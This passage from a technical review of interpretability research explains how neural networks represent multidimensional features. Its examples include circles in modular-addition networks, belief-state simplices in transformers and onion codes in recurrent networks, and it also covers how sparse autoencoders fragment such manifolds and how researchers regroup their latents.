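$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

For 3 + 5 modulo 7 with a frequency of 1, the points are the same as in the idealized weekday circle, so 3 is at (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97). The first formula gives 0.20 + 0.42 = 0.62, and the second gives −0.10 + 0.88 = 0.78. The point (0.62, 0.78) represents 1, the correct answer.

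Replacing 3 with 4, which is at (−0.90, −0.43), leaves the first coordinates of the inputs unchanged, but the first formula now gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, and the answer is 2. The first coordinates alone therefore do not determine even the first coordinate of the sum. A lookup table with 49 entries could work from the second coordinates alone, but the formulas need both coordinates.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate $c$ a score of $\cos w(a+b-c)$. In the example, 1 scores 1.00 and its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.62. Modulo 113, the neighbours would score 0.998 at a frequency of 1, barely less than the correct answer. The network adds the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the next number up would score about −2.

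The matrix that leads from the MLP neurons to the logits has almost all its weight in ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by removing or replacing parts of the network:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the ten directions of the MLP activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas, each with one frequency | 0.00000025 |

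Guessing at random would give a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73, so the network without the ten directions is worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits also raised the loss significantly. These tests removed each frequency's cosine and sine together, so they show that the network needs the five planes. The formula is the evidence that the two coordinates of each plane work as a unit, because each coordinate of the sum depends on both coordinates of each input.

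This network also shows that the statistical and computational definitions of a unit can conflict. Because 113 is prime, a number's position on one circle determines its position on the other four, so the five circles are a single ten-dimensional feature under the separability criterion. But the network processes each circle separately. Most neurons follow a formula with a single frequency, and each group of neurons affects the logits only at its own frequency.

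The circles form before the network succeeds on new sums. Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism developed between about epochs 1,400 and 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while the loss on new sums stayed high. Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the setting in which researchers have most completely demonstrated how to track a mechanism through training.

A theory called neural collapse predicts that a network will spread its classes as far apart as possible, which takes 96 dimensions for addition modulo 97. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, explain why a network can instead arrange the classes on a circle in two dimensions. As the number of classes $K$ grows, the amount by which maximum separation lowers the classification loss relative to the circle stays bounded. But the circle reduces the weight decay term, a penalty on large weights,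 by an amount that grows in proportion to $K$. The circle therefore has the lower total loss once the penalty's strength exceeds a threshold proportional to $1/K$. This fits the finding by Nanda and colleagues that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularization. However, the theory describes a single circle, while the network Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five.

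### The clock and the pizza

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found is called the clock because it adds angles the way a clock adds hours. It has to multiply coordinates of the two inputs, which attention can do. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and compared one with ordinary attention to one whose attention was held constant. They concluded that the second used a different procedure, which they named the pizza.

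The pizza procedure starts by averaging the two points. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. Modulo 7, these are the pairs that add up to 1:

| Pair | Midpoint | Distance from centre |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | (−0.90, −0.43) | 1.00 |
| 0 + 1 | (0.81, 0.39) | 0.90 |
| 3 + 5 | (−0.56, −0.27) | 0.62 |
| 2 + 6 | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.22 |

To find the answer, the network has to identify the line, whichever side of the centre the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLUs. The resulting score is

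$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first is the midpoint's distance from the centre. Pairs that are nearly opposite each other on the circle, such as 2 and 6, therefore give a weak signal. Extra circles help because a pair that is nearly opposite on one may be close together on another.

The experiments were consistent with this weakness. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the embeddings of the constant-attention network, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, compared with 100% for the network with ordinary attention. With one circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

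Later work disputes the distinction between the clock and pizza procedures. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues examined the inputs to neurons in the published clock and pizza networks, one frequency at a time. In both networks, two principal components explained more than 99% of the variance and the points formed a disc, as the pizza procedure predicts. The researchers also trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pairs of numbers activated the neurons most strongly. The two kinds of attention were almost indistinguishable by this measure. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds a single procedure in both networks, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a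 number from its remainders.

The two groups may disagree partly because they examined different stages of the computation. Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on the outputs. In one network, the score for the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the inputs, and in the other it depended on that distance much less. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked at the first layer of neurons. On either account, the numbers lie on circles and the network needs both coordinates of each plane.

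The architecture affects how many dimensions hold the pair of inputs. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concatenated the two embeddings before feeding them into an MLP, instead of adding them, four principal components each explained about a quarter of the variance, and the points formed a torus. The separability criterion splits the torus into two circles but does not split the disc, even though both come from the same two independent inputs.

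Networks can also solve this task without circular embeddings. Under a strict test, 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings, compared with between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others placed the numbers along a line or on a curve in three dimensions. The researchers left the algorithms of these networks for future study.

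### Beliefs about hidden states

A second group of experiments uses next-token prediction, the task language models are trained on. The text comes from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. To predict the next token as well as possible, an observer has to track a belief state, which is the list of probabilities of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

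Suppose a process has three hidden states, A, B and C. Each state emits its own letter 85% of the time and each of the other letters 7.5% of the time, and at each step the process has a 5% chance of moving to each of the other two states. An observer who starts out considering the states equally likely and sees the letter A should assign them probabilities of (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If the next letter is B, the probabilities become (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If the letters had come in the opposite order, they would be (0.59, 0.36, 0.05).

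Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief is a point in a triangle, the two-dimensional case of a shape called a simplex. Each new letter maps the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Repeating this over many letters produces a fractal.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer on Mess3, a process of this kind. They used linear regression to look for the correct beliefs in its 64-dimensional residual stream, and found the fractal in a two-dimensional subspace. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every input to the centre of the triangle, so the method did not itself impose the shape.

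This feature cannot be split into two independent coordinates. If two perpendicular coordinates were independent, every value of one would occur with every value of the other, and the outline of the points would be a rectangle. The Mess3 beliefs are symmetric across the three states, so their outline has threefold symmetry, which a rectangle cannot have.

A feature may also be spread over several layers. In a second process, two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Different beliefs about this process can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. Shai and colleagues could not recover these beliefs from any single layer, but could from all the layers together. Distances between the recovered beliefs correlated much more strongly with distances between the true beliefs ($R^2$ = 0.95) than with distances between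 next-token predictions ($R^2$ = 0.31).

These results show that the beliefs can be read from the activations, which is weaker than what the ablations established for modular addition. Shai and colleagues said that they had not directly tested whether the network uses the beliefs to carry out Bayesian updating. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies the same trained network because the correct output for any belief can be calculated exactly and compared with the output after an intervention. Its main result is that probes fitted without regularization tend to favour features that fail under intervention. The linear regression in the 2024 experiment was such a probe.

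### When a belief space splits into smaller ones

When several hidden processes run at once, a network could track the probability of every combination of their states or track each process separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested which of these transformers do. They ran five processes in parallel, choosing processes for which beliefs about the hidden state vary in two dimensions. They merged the five outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432, and nothing in the data marked the tokens as having parts.

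Tracking all combinations of the five processes' states takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. In the trained network, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance. The joint representation would have needed 135 to reach that share. The researchers located each process's subspace by varying that process's outputs while holding those of the other four fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12, so they were close to perpendicular. Larger networks with 480 dimensions, enough for all combinations, also represented the processes separately.

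Separate tracking loses no information if the processes are conditionally independent, meaning that once the token is known, the belief about each process can be updated without reference to the others. This condition is weaker than the separability criterion, which requires the values themselves to be independent. In another experiment, the processes formed a chain in which each depended on the outputs of those before it. This made their states correlated, but the network again represented them separately.

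Shai and colleagues also replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are genuine, so its beliefs about the five processes become entangled, and tracking each process separately loses information. The networks' activations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to ten when 20% of the tokens were replaced, but with more noise they later expanded into further dimensions and the networks recovered some of the lost accuracy. The researchers interpret this as a built-in bias toward separate subspaces. Recurrent networks showed this bias only partly, since the larger ones spread their variance more evenly over many dimensions.

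### A code that uses magnitude

Recurrent networks also include a case where dividing the activations into subspaces fails. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single state vector. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a common type of recurrent network, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. They expected the state vector to have a separate subspace for each position in the sequence.

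The smallest networks instead used magnitude to encode each token's position. As a simplified example, let the symbol *a* be (1, 0) and *b* be (0, 1), and multiply the first token by 1, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.01. The sequence *b, a, a* is stored as (0.11, 1). The largest part is *b*, so the network outputs *b* and subtracts (0, 1), leaving (0.11, 0). The largest part is now *a* at a scale of 0.1, and subtracting it leaves (0.01, 0), the final *a*. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network peels off one layer at a time. No direction or plane belongs to the second position, because the first coordinate contains both the second and third tokens.

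To test the idea, they tried to change one or more tokens in the stored sequence and checked whether the network then produced the intended sequence. The linear methods swapped subspaces assigned to single tokens or to pairs of neighbouring tokens. The onion method subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, scaled for the position.

| Intervention | 64 dimensions | 128 | 512 | 1,024 |
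|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace for each token | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The onion method also works in the largest networks, where using a separate subspace for each position works as well, so its success does not prove that a network relies on magnitude. The evidence that the 64-dimensional network does so also includes the failure of the linear methods and the behavior of its gates, which control how much of each input enters the state. These gates close gradually and together, which gives each later token a smaller scale. In the 1,024-dimensional network, different gates close sharply at different positions, so each position gets its own subspace.

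An onion code is still a sum of vectors, but it breaks Olah's rule that scaling a feature changes its intensity and not its meaning, because scaling a token's vector changes the token's position in the sequence. This is a more serious problem for the subspace proposal than the weekday circle is for the view that features are single directions, because the subspace proposal keeps Olah's rule and only allows features to have more dimensions. Treating the whole state as a single large block would not separate the stored tokens.

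*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) still lists the GRU result as a counterexample to the claim that all features are linear. But Csordás and colleagues note that the GRU's code suits only sequences that a network reads out in order or in reverse. They suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since language models also have to fit many features into limited space, but they did not test this.

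### From small networks to language models

Training can thus produce features that need several coordinates at once, and the modular-addition networks compute with them. These results do not show how common such features are in large models. Researchers chose tasks whose solutions have a known shape, and each network learned only one task. A pretrained language model that can do arithmetic may not use the same method. The belief experiments of 2024 used processes with only three to five hidden states, whereas the beliefs needed for natural language would not fit in a residual stream without compression.

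*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes an intermediate case, a language model trained on natural-looking text whose generation depended on a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring. A linear map could recover the model's beliefs about the variable from its residual stream. A control model that had seen the same eight states but had not learned their order scored only about 0.08 lower in $R^2$, so much of this accuracy came from recognizing the current state from the text.

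In an ordinary pretrained model, nobody knows the hidden states in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE latents whose activations form a simplex and found 13 candidates. Latents can span such a shape without the model using it to represent beliefs, so Levinson tested whether position within the simplex carried more predictive information than any single latent. Position had a highly significant advantage near the corners for three candidates and in the interior for four. Levinson presents these results as preliminary evidence.

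## Finding subspaces with sparse autoencoders

Levinson's search for multidimensional features and several others start from the latents of an SAE, which can reveal features that nobody thought to look for. But each latent has a single direction, so a feature that occupies a plane can appear only as a group of latents, and the dictionary does not show which latents belong together. To find the plane, a researcher has to know how training splits it among latents and then regroup them.

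### Covering a circle with single directions

Suppose a feature's points lie on a circle around zero, and the SAE can activate only one latent for each point. The best choice is the latent whose direction is nearest to the point. If the angle between the point and that direction is $\varphi$, the error is at least $\sin\varphi$ times the radius, whatever the latent's activation. To keep the error below 10% of the radius, every point has to be within 5.7 degrees of some latent's direction.

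In a standard SAE, activations are zero or positive, so each latent covers only a ray starting at zero, and the circle needs 32 latents. If activations could be negative, each latent would cover a whole line through zero, and 16 would be enough. Reducing the error to 1% takes 315 rays or 158 lines, about ten times as many. With two latents active at once, three rays 120 degrees apart or two perpendicular lines are enough to reach every point in the plane exactly.

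Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. Let a feature occupy $d$ dimensions at a distance $t$ from zero, and let at most $k$ latents be active for it, with $k$ smaller than $d$. To reconstruct every point to within an error $\varepsilon$, the number of latents $N$ must satisfy

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

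where $C$ does not depend on the error. The proof compares areas. The points within $\varepsilon$ of the span of $k$ latents form a thin band on the sphere, and the area of the band shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{d-k}$. Since $N$ latents offer at most $kN^k$ such spans, $N$ has to grow until the bands cover the feature.

| Dimensions of the feature | Latents active for it | Exponent | Growth of the bound when the error falls tenfold |
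|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 times |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 100 times |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 3.2 times |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 1 billion times |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 10 times |

The ten-dimensional case is plausible. In GPT-2, it took ten dimensions to capture 90% of the variance in the parts of an SAE's reconstructions that concerned time. When Dalili and Mahdavi approximated each of these parts with a single latent's direction, the largest error fell only slowly as they added more directions to choose from.

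One of the two conditions that limit what the bound explains is that the feature must fill a patch of the sphere in its subspace. Seven exact weekday points do not fill a patch, and seven latents reconstruct them without error. A curve such as a helix does not fill one either, so the number of rays needed to cover it grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, even if the curve winds through many dimensions.

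The other condition is that fewer latents are active than the feature has dimensions. SAEs for language models typically activate dozens of latents per token, which is enough for one plane, but several features may have to share them. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on artificial activations, each the sum of four out of 256 features with known subspaces. They used a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latent activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. For each feature, they counted the latents that made up 90% of the SAE's contribution within that feature's subspace.

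| Active latents per input | 1 dimension | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| 32 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |

Most of the counts are close to two per dimension, as expected if latents point both ways along each axis. Only the 16-dimensional features shattered, and only under the tighter limit, where the SAE explained just 47% of the variance in their subspaces. The four-dimensional features were unaffected, so a shortage of active latents poorly explains why something as small as the weekday circle splits.

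Splitting also requires more data. Without noise, two points that are not in line with the centre are enough to determine a plane. But Dalili and Mahdavi also show that the SAE needs at least $(N-1)\ln(19N)$ points for a 95% chance that every one of $N$ evenly used lines receives at least one. That is 86 points for 16 lines and about 1,260 for 158.

### Why the sparsity penalty favours extra directions

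The L1 penalty, which penalizes total activation, better explains the weekday circle. A single latent pointing toward Tuesday needs less total activation than two latents along the plane's axes. Dalili and Mahdavi extend this observation to whole dictionaries, using a loss equal to half the squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the activations.

For a point at 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71), with $\lambda$ = 0.1 and one latent along each axis, the penalty shrinks both activations from 0.71 to 0.61. This leaves an error of 0.1 along each axis and a total loss of 0.131. The combined error along the diagonal is 0.14. If a latent is added in that direction, raising its activation from zero reduces the error term at a rate of 0.14 and increases the penalty at a rate of 0.1. At the optimum, only the diagonal latent is active, with an activation of 0.9, and the loss is 0.095.

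Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any direction in the subspace other than the axes, not just the diagonal, lowers the average loss over the sphere, as long as $\lambda$ is below $t/\sqrt{d}$. For a circle of radius 1, the limit is 0.71. The extra direction helps even though the two axes already span the plane. A dictionary with spare latents would not settle on the axes and leave the spare latents as copies of them, because rotating one copy slightly towards the diagonal lowers the loss.

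The argument assumes that the SAE finds the best activations for every input, but a trained encoder only approximates them. It also depends on the L1 penalty. A TopK SAE has no penalty on activation size, so it penalizes two activations of 0.71 no more than one activation of 1. It does limit the number of active latents per input, and a diagonal latent would free one of them to represent another feature, so TopK training could also favor splitting planes. Dalili and Mahdavi say, however, that they have not shown that TopK training must produce a fragmented dictionary.

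### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace, and the same group is active at every point. The group is no larger than the manifold's ambient dimension.
- In shattering, each latent responds to its own region, and two latents of the group are rarely active together.
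- In dilution, several latents are active at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The whole group is much larger than the ambient dimension.

For the days of the week, shattering would mean one latent per day. Dilution might mean overlapping latents, such as one for Saturday, one for the weekend and one for Friday to Sunday, with several active for any given day. Bhalla and colleagues call both arrangements tiling because each latent covers only part of the manifold.

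They also prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. The dictionary must contain $k$ directions that span the manifold's $k$-dimensional subspace, and the overlap between any two of its directions must be below $1/(2k-1)$. For a plane, the limit is 1/3, so all directions must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. At most two lines in a plane can be that far apart, so the guarantee applies only if the SAE has learned no third direction in the plane, and the L1 penalty encourages the SAE to learn one. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealized procedure for choosing activations.

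To study the regimes in a controlled setting, Bhalla and colleagues built 48 manifolds from eight shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and placed them in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of points from four manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, varying the number of active latents from 3 to 25, and measured how well each manifold could be reconstructed from about as many latents as its ambient dimension. Reconstruction was best with around four active latents. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with many more, redundant latents fired at each point. Even at the best setting, most manifolds cannot have been fully captured, because the four manifolds in an activation together need 10.5 coordinates on average and only four latents were active.

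In a real language model, the same test gave a clear result. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using five designs:

- Standard SAEs have an L1 penalty.
- JumpReLU SAEs set activations below a learned threshold to zero.
- TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of activations per input.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep a fixed average number over a batch of inputs.
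- Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries of increasing size.

The test manifolds came from prompts in which one property varied, such as the temperature, a person's age, the day or the year. For each manifold, the researchers added latents one at a time, each time choosing the latent whose direction explained the most remaining variance. Averaged over manifolds and SAE designs, the reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents was well above the ambient dimension, then levelled off. The researchers conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

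In Llama, unlike in the artificial test, nobody knows a manifold's true contribution to the activations. The weekday prompts also varied the time of day, for instance, so some of the latents counted may represent other properties. But the responses of individual latents also point to tiling. On the years manifold, most of the SAEs had latents for the last digit, which fired every ten years, and latents that carried information about the decade. A last-digit latent covers about twenty separate points on a 199-year timeline, which isn't enough to infer the shape of the whole manifold.

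Dalili and Mahdavi found similar fragmentation in an SAE that Engels and colleagues had trained for Mistral 7B. They selected latents that responded to at least 20% of the occurrences of some month name and to fewer than 1% of other tokens, which gave 77 latents for the 12 months. The 12 latents that contributed most at the various points of the circle accounted for only 28% of the total activation of the 77.

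Their measurement of redundancy across whole dictionaries is weaker evidence. They clustered latents with similar directions and divided the number of latents in each cluster by the number of dimensions that held 80% of its variance. The median ratio was 1.67 for Mistral 7B and 2.18 for GPT-2. However, even a large cluster of perpendicular directions would have a ratio of about 1.25, because 80% of its variance fits in 80% of its dimensions.

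Dilution could account for several known problems with SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different latents, as we would expect if many ways of tiling a manifold are equally good. Bhalla and colleagues found that the directions learned by different SAEs matched poorly, but that their activations matched well when the inputs were restricted to a single manifold. Steering a model by changing one latent can also push the activation off the manifold instead of along it. And a description of one latent, such as "years ending in 7", gives little information about the shape of the whole manifold.

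Replacing directions with points would not solve the problem. Some SAEs store points and reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of nearby ones. If an activation contains both a weekday and a month, each point has to represent a combination of the two. Bhalla and colleagues prove that such points cannot lie close to either manifold alone. Covering every combination of seven days and twelve months would take 84 points, whereas an SAE that adds directions could represent them with 19 directions.

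### How a manifold can use up a dictionary

If a common manifold takes up many latents, fewer are left for rare features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as a problem of allocation. An SAE with $N$ latents assigns $n_i$ of them to feature $i$ so as to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i)$$

where $p_i$ is how often the feature occurs and $L_i(n)$ is the loss on it when it has $n$ latents. A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. If all features were like this, an SAE with $N$ latents would learn the $N$ most common ones.

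An SAE's loss can keep falling as it uses more latents to represent a single manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on a single circle, the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens of latents. For some other shapes, it was still falling with many thousands of latents.

In this model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each manifold falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents assigned to it. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to $N$, the total number of latents. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. For example, with $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.1, an SAE with ten times as many latents finds 5.4 times as many features.

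A single manifold can take up most of an SAE's latents. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, with $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents on the manifold. A rough calculation with $\beta$ = 0.1 gives a similar figure. The last latent on the manifold reduces the loss by about $0.1\,n^{-1.1}$, and a latent for a new on/off feature reduces it by $i^{-1.5}$. The two are equal when $n$ is about 97 million and $i$ is about 3.3 million.

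Michaud and colleagues do not know whether real SAEs are in this situation, because no one has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ for the features of a language model. When the points varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the SAEs did not tile the manifold and the loss levelled off early. They consider this their most important observation, and a reassuring one. Real features probably vary in distance from the centre too, since the radius of the weekday circle in GPT-2 depends on how strongly the model represents a day.

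The distance may matter because a ReLU latent fires when the activation's component along some direction exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.94, the latent fires for points within 20 degrees of that direction at a distance of 1 and within 62 degrees at a distance of 2, but it never fires at a distance of 0.5. No single threshold isolates a narrow sector at all distances. A TopK SAE instead keeps only the latents with the largest values. Doubling an activation roughly doubles all of these values, so which latents fire depends mainly on the angle. Consistent with this, Bhalla and colleagues found that TopK SAEs divided the space around the weekdays by angle, whereas L1 SAEs divided it along straight lines. Varying intensity may therefore protect TopK dictionaries less than it protected the ReLU SAEs in this experiment.

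### Grouping latents by direction

The first systematic attempt to reassemble such features came from Engels and colleagues. Their method relies on the splitting that the sparsity penalty encourages. If an SAE has learned many latents in a plane, neighbouring ones will have similar directions. The search has four steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every two latents' directions, remove the links below a threshold, and treat each set of latents that remain connected as a cluster. Spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network of similarities into groups, is an alternative.
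2. Run the SAE on many activations and set all latents outside the cluster to zero. The result is a reconstruction from that cluster alone. Skip inputs for which none of its latents is active.
3. Apply PCA to the reconstructions and project them onto components 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5.
4. Look for shapes by eye, or compute the separability and mixture indices in each of these planes and average them.

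If seven latents, one for each day of the week, are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62. Linking latents whose similarity exceeds 0.5 joins all seven into a ring, even though Monday and Thursday have a similarity of −0.90. A threshold of 0.7 would leave all seven separate. No positive threshold would link two perpendicular latents, so the method can find a plane that the SAE covers with closely spaced latents but would miss one that it represents with a latent along each of two perpendicular axes.

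Clustering can also separate latents that lie in the same plane. Suppose three latents lie in one plane at 0, 30 and 91 degrees. With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.5, the first two form a cluster and the third is left out, because its similarities to them are −0.02 and 0.48.

The method worked on artificial data made of several circles. Engels and colleagues then applied it to existing SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 and to SAEs they trained on layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B. In layer 7 of GPT-2, they found clusters whose reconstructions formed circles for the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

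The researchers ranked the 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index. The days came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The researchers had already identified these three circles by eye, so the ranking tests the indices more than it demonstrates automatic discovery. The result is fairly good for the indices, but it depends on how they are combined. When the researchers ranked the clusters on each index separately and used the better of the two positions, the days came 8th and the years 12th, but the months fell to 105th, so the months must have been outside the top 50 on both indices.

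Twenty-five clusters besides the days and years scored higher than the months, but the researchers did not find comparably clear shapes in them. They write that it is "unclear why we did not find more interpretable multi-dimensional features" and offer four possible explanations: they may have failed to interpret some of the high-scoring clusters, most such features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may be few such features.

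The method makes the second and third explanations plausible. It scores only two-dimensional projections, so a feature that needs three or more coordinates at once may not stand out in any of them. It also averages scores over several planes, which lowers the score of a feature that forms a clear circle in only one. A later comparison found that cosine similarity is a doubtful guide to which latents belong together.

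### Grouping latents by co-activation

Bhalla and colleagues group latents by when they are active instead of where they point. Simple counts of joint activity would be misleading, because a latent that is nearly always on co-occurs with everything, and two latents may occur together only because both accompany a third. To separate these effects, the researchers borrow the Ising model from physics, which describes a collection of two-state units that influence one another in pairs. Each latent $i$ gets the value $s_i$ = 1 when it is active and −1 when it is not, and the model assigns each pattern of activity the probability

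$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}s_is_j + \sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each latent is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ is zero exactly when latents $i$ and $j$ are independent given the states of all the others. For example, a temperature latent and a weekday latent will be correlated if weather reports often mention both. But if a third latent marks weather reports and fully explains the correlation, their coupling is zero. The coupling corrects only for influences that some latent in the dictionary records.

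The sign of the coupling depends on how the SAE represents the manifold. Suppose two latents are each active on 1% of tokens and no other latents are involved. If they were independent, they would be active together on one token in 10,000. If they are active together on only one in a million, as in shattering, the coupling is −1.16. If each is active half the time the other is, as might happen in capture, the coupling is 1.32. Both links are strong, so the search uses the absolute value of the coupling. In dilution, a group has both positive and negative couplings.

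The full procedure has four steps:

1. Record which latents are active on each of a large number of inputs.
2. Fit the couplings by predicting each latent's state from the states of the others. This avoids summing over all possible patterns, which would be infeasible. A penalty removes weakly supported couplings.
3. Divide the latents into groups with strong couplings inside them, using the Louvain method, a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks.
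4. Apply PCA to the activations of each group and keep the groups in which a few components hold most of the variance, with a sharp drop after them.

In the test with 48 artificial manifolds, the groups of latents matched the true manifolds well, and reconstructions from the groups reproduced the original shapes. The match was clearest with about 8 to 16 active latents, and the groups began to break up when more were active.

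The researchers compared five ways to measure whether two latents in Llama-3.1-8B belong together. They chose three known manifolds (colours, days and temperature), took the three most relevant latents for each, and checked whether each measure gave high values for pairs from the same group and low values for pairs from different groups.

| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | Directions of the latents | Failed to recover the groups |
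| Pearson correlation | Strengths of activation | Failed to recover the groups |
| Pointwise mutual information | Joint activity relative to chance | Not among the clearest |
| Conditional co-activation | Probability that one is active when the other is | Among the clearest |
| Ising coupling | Joint activity after accounting for all other latents | Among the clearest |

Correlation fails for latents that exclude each other because they are off nearly all the time. In the example with two latents that are each active on 1% of tokens and almost never together, the correlation between their on/off states is only −0.01. Conditional co-activation did pick out the groups, which it could not have done if their latents had never been active together, so the result fits dilution better than shattering.

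The comparison involved only nine latents, and the researchers judged the outcome from the pattern of similarities. Conditional co-activation did about as well as the Ising model and is much simpler to compute, so the test does not show that the Ising model is necessary. The failure of cosine similarity is compatible with the circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. It suggests that clustering by direction finds some features and misses others, which supports the third explanation offered by Engels and colleagues.

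Bhalla and colleagues applied the whole procedure to a BatchTopK SAE for Llama with 32,768 latents, 64 of them active on average. The procedure recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias without labels. It also found a previously undescribed manifold that represents uncertainty in scientific texts, from precise measurements to large errors.

They still describe recovery from a trained SAE as "possible but unreliable" and as a workaround. Latents that respond to several manifolds at once blur the boundaries between groups. Consistently positive or negative couplings produce well-defined groups, but the mixed couplings of dilution do not, so the procedure needs the final PCA check. They say that SAEs for language models are in the dilution regime.

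### Candidates for intervention

Both searches produce candidate subspaces. A cluster with a circular reconstruction is evidence that the activations contain a circle, at least as the SAE reconstructs them. A group of coupled latents is evidence that those latents respond to related inputs. Neither the searches nor the irreducibility indices can show that the model uses the shape.

The search found well-ordered circles for days and months in GPT-2, but the model could not do calendar arithmetic. When Engels and colleagues tested it on questions such as which day is two days after Monday, it got 8 of 49 right, and for months it got 10 of 144. Random guessing would get about 7 and 12. GPT-2 may use the circles for something else, but the search does not show what that is.

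Mistral 7B did much better on such questions, and Engels and colleagues could change its answers by changing activations within the weekday plane that the clustering had found. Bhalla and colleagues also report steering experiments for temperature, age, years, colours and days, but none for scientific uncertainty. The uncertainty manifold remains a hypothesis about what Llama represents, with no evidence yet that it affects what the model writes.

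## Detectors whose unit is a subspace, tested on synthetic data

Regrouping an SAE's latents after training is unreliable, so several research groups have built detectors that learn subspaces from the start. In most of them, the dictionary consists of blocks, small groups of directions that switch on or off together. The detector can activate only a few blocks for each input, but it can use any combination of the directions within an active block. Researchers have tested these detectors on synthetic activations because those are the only activations whose true features they know.

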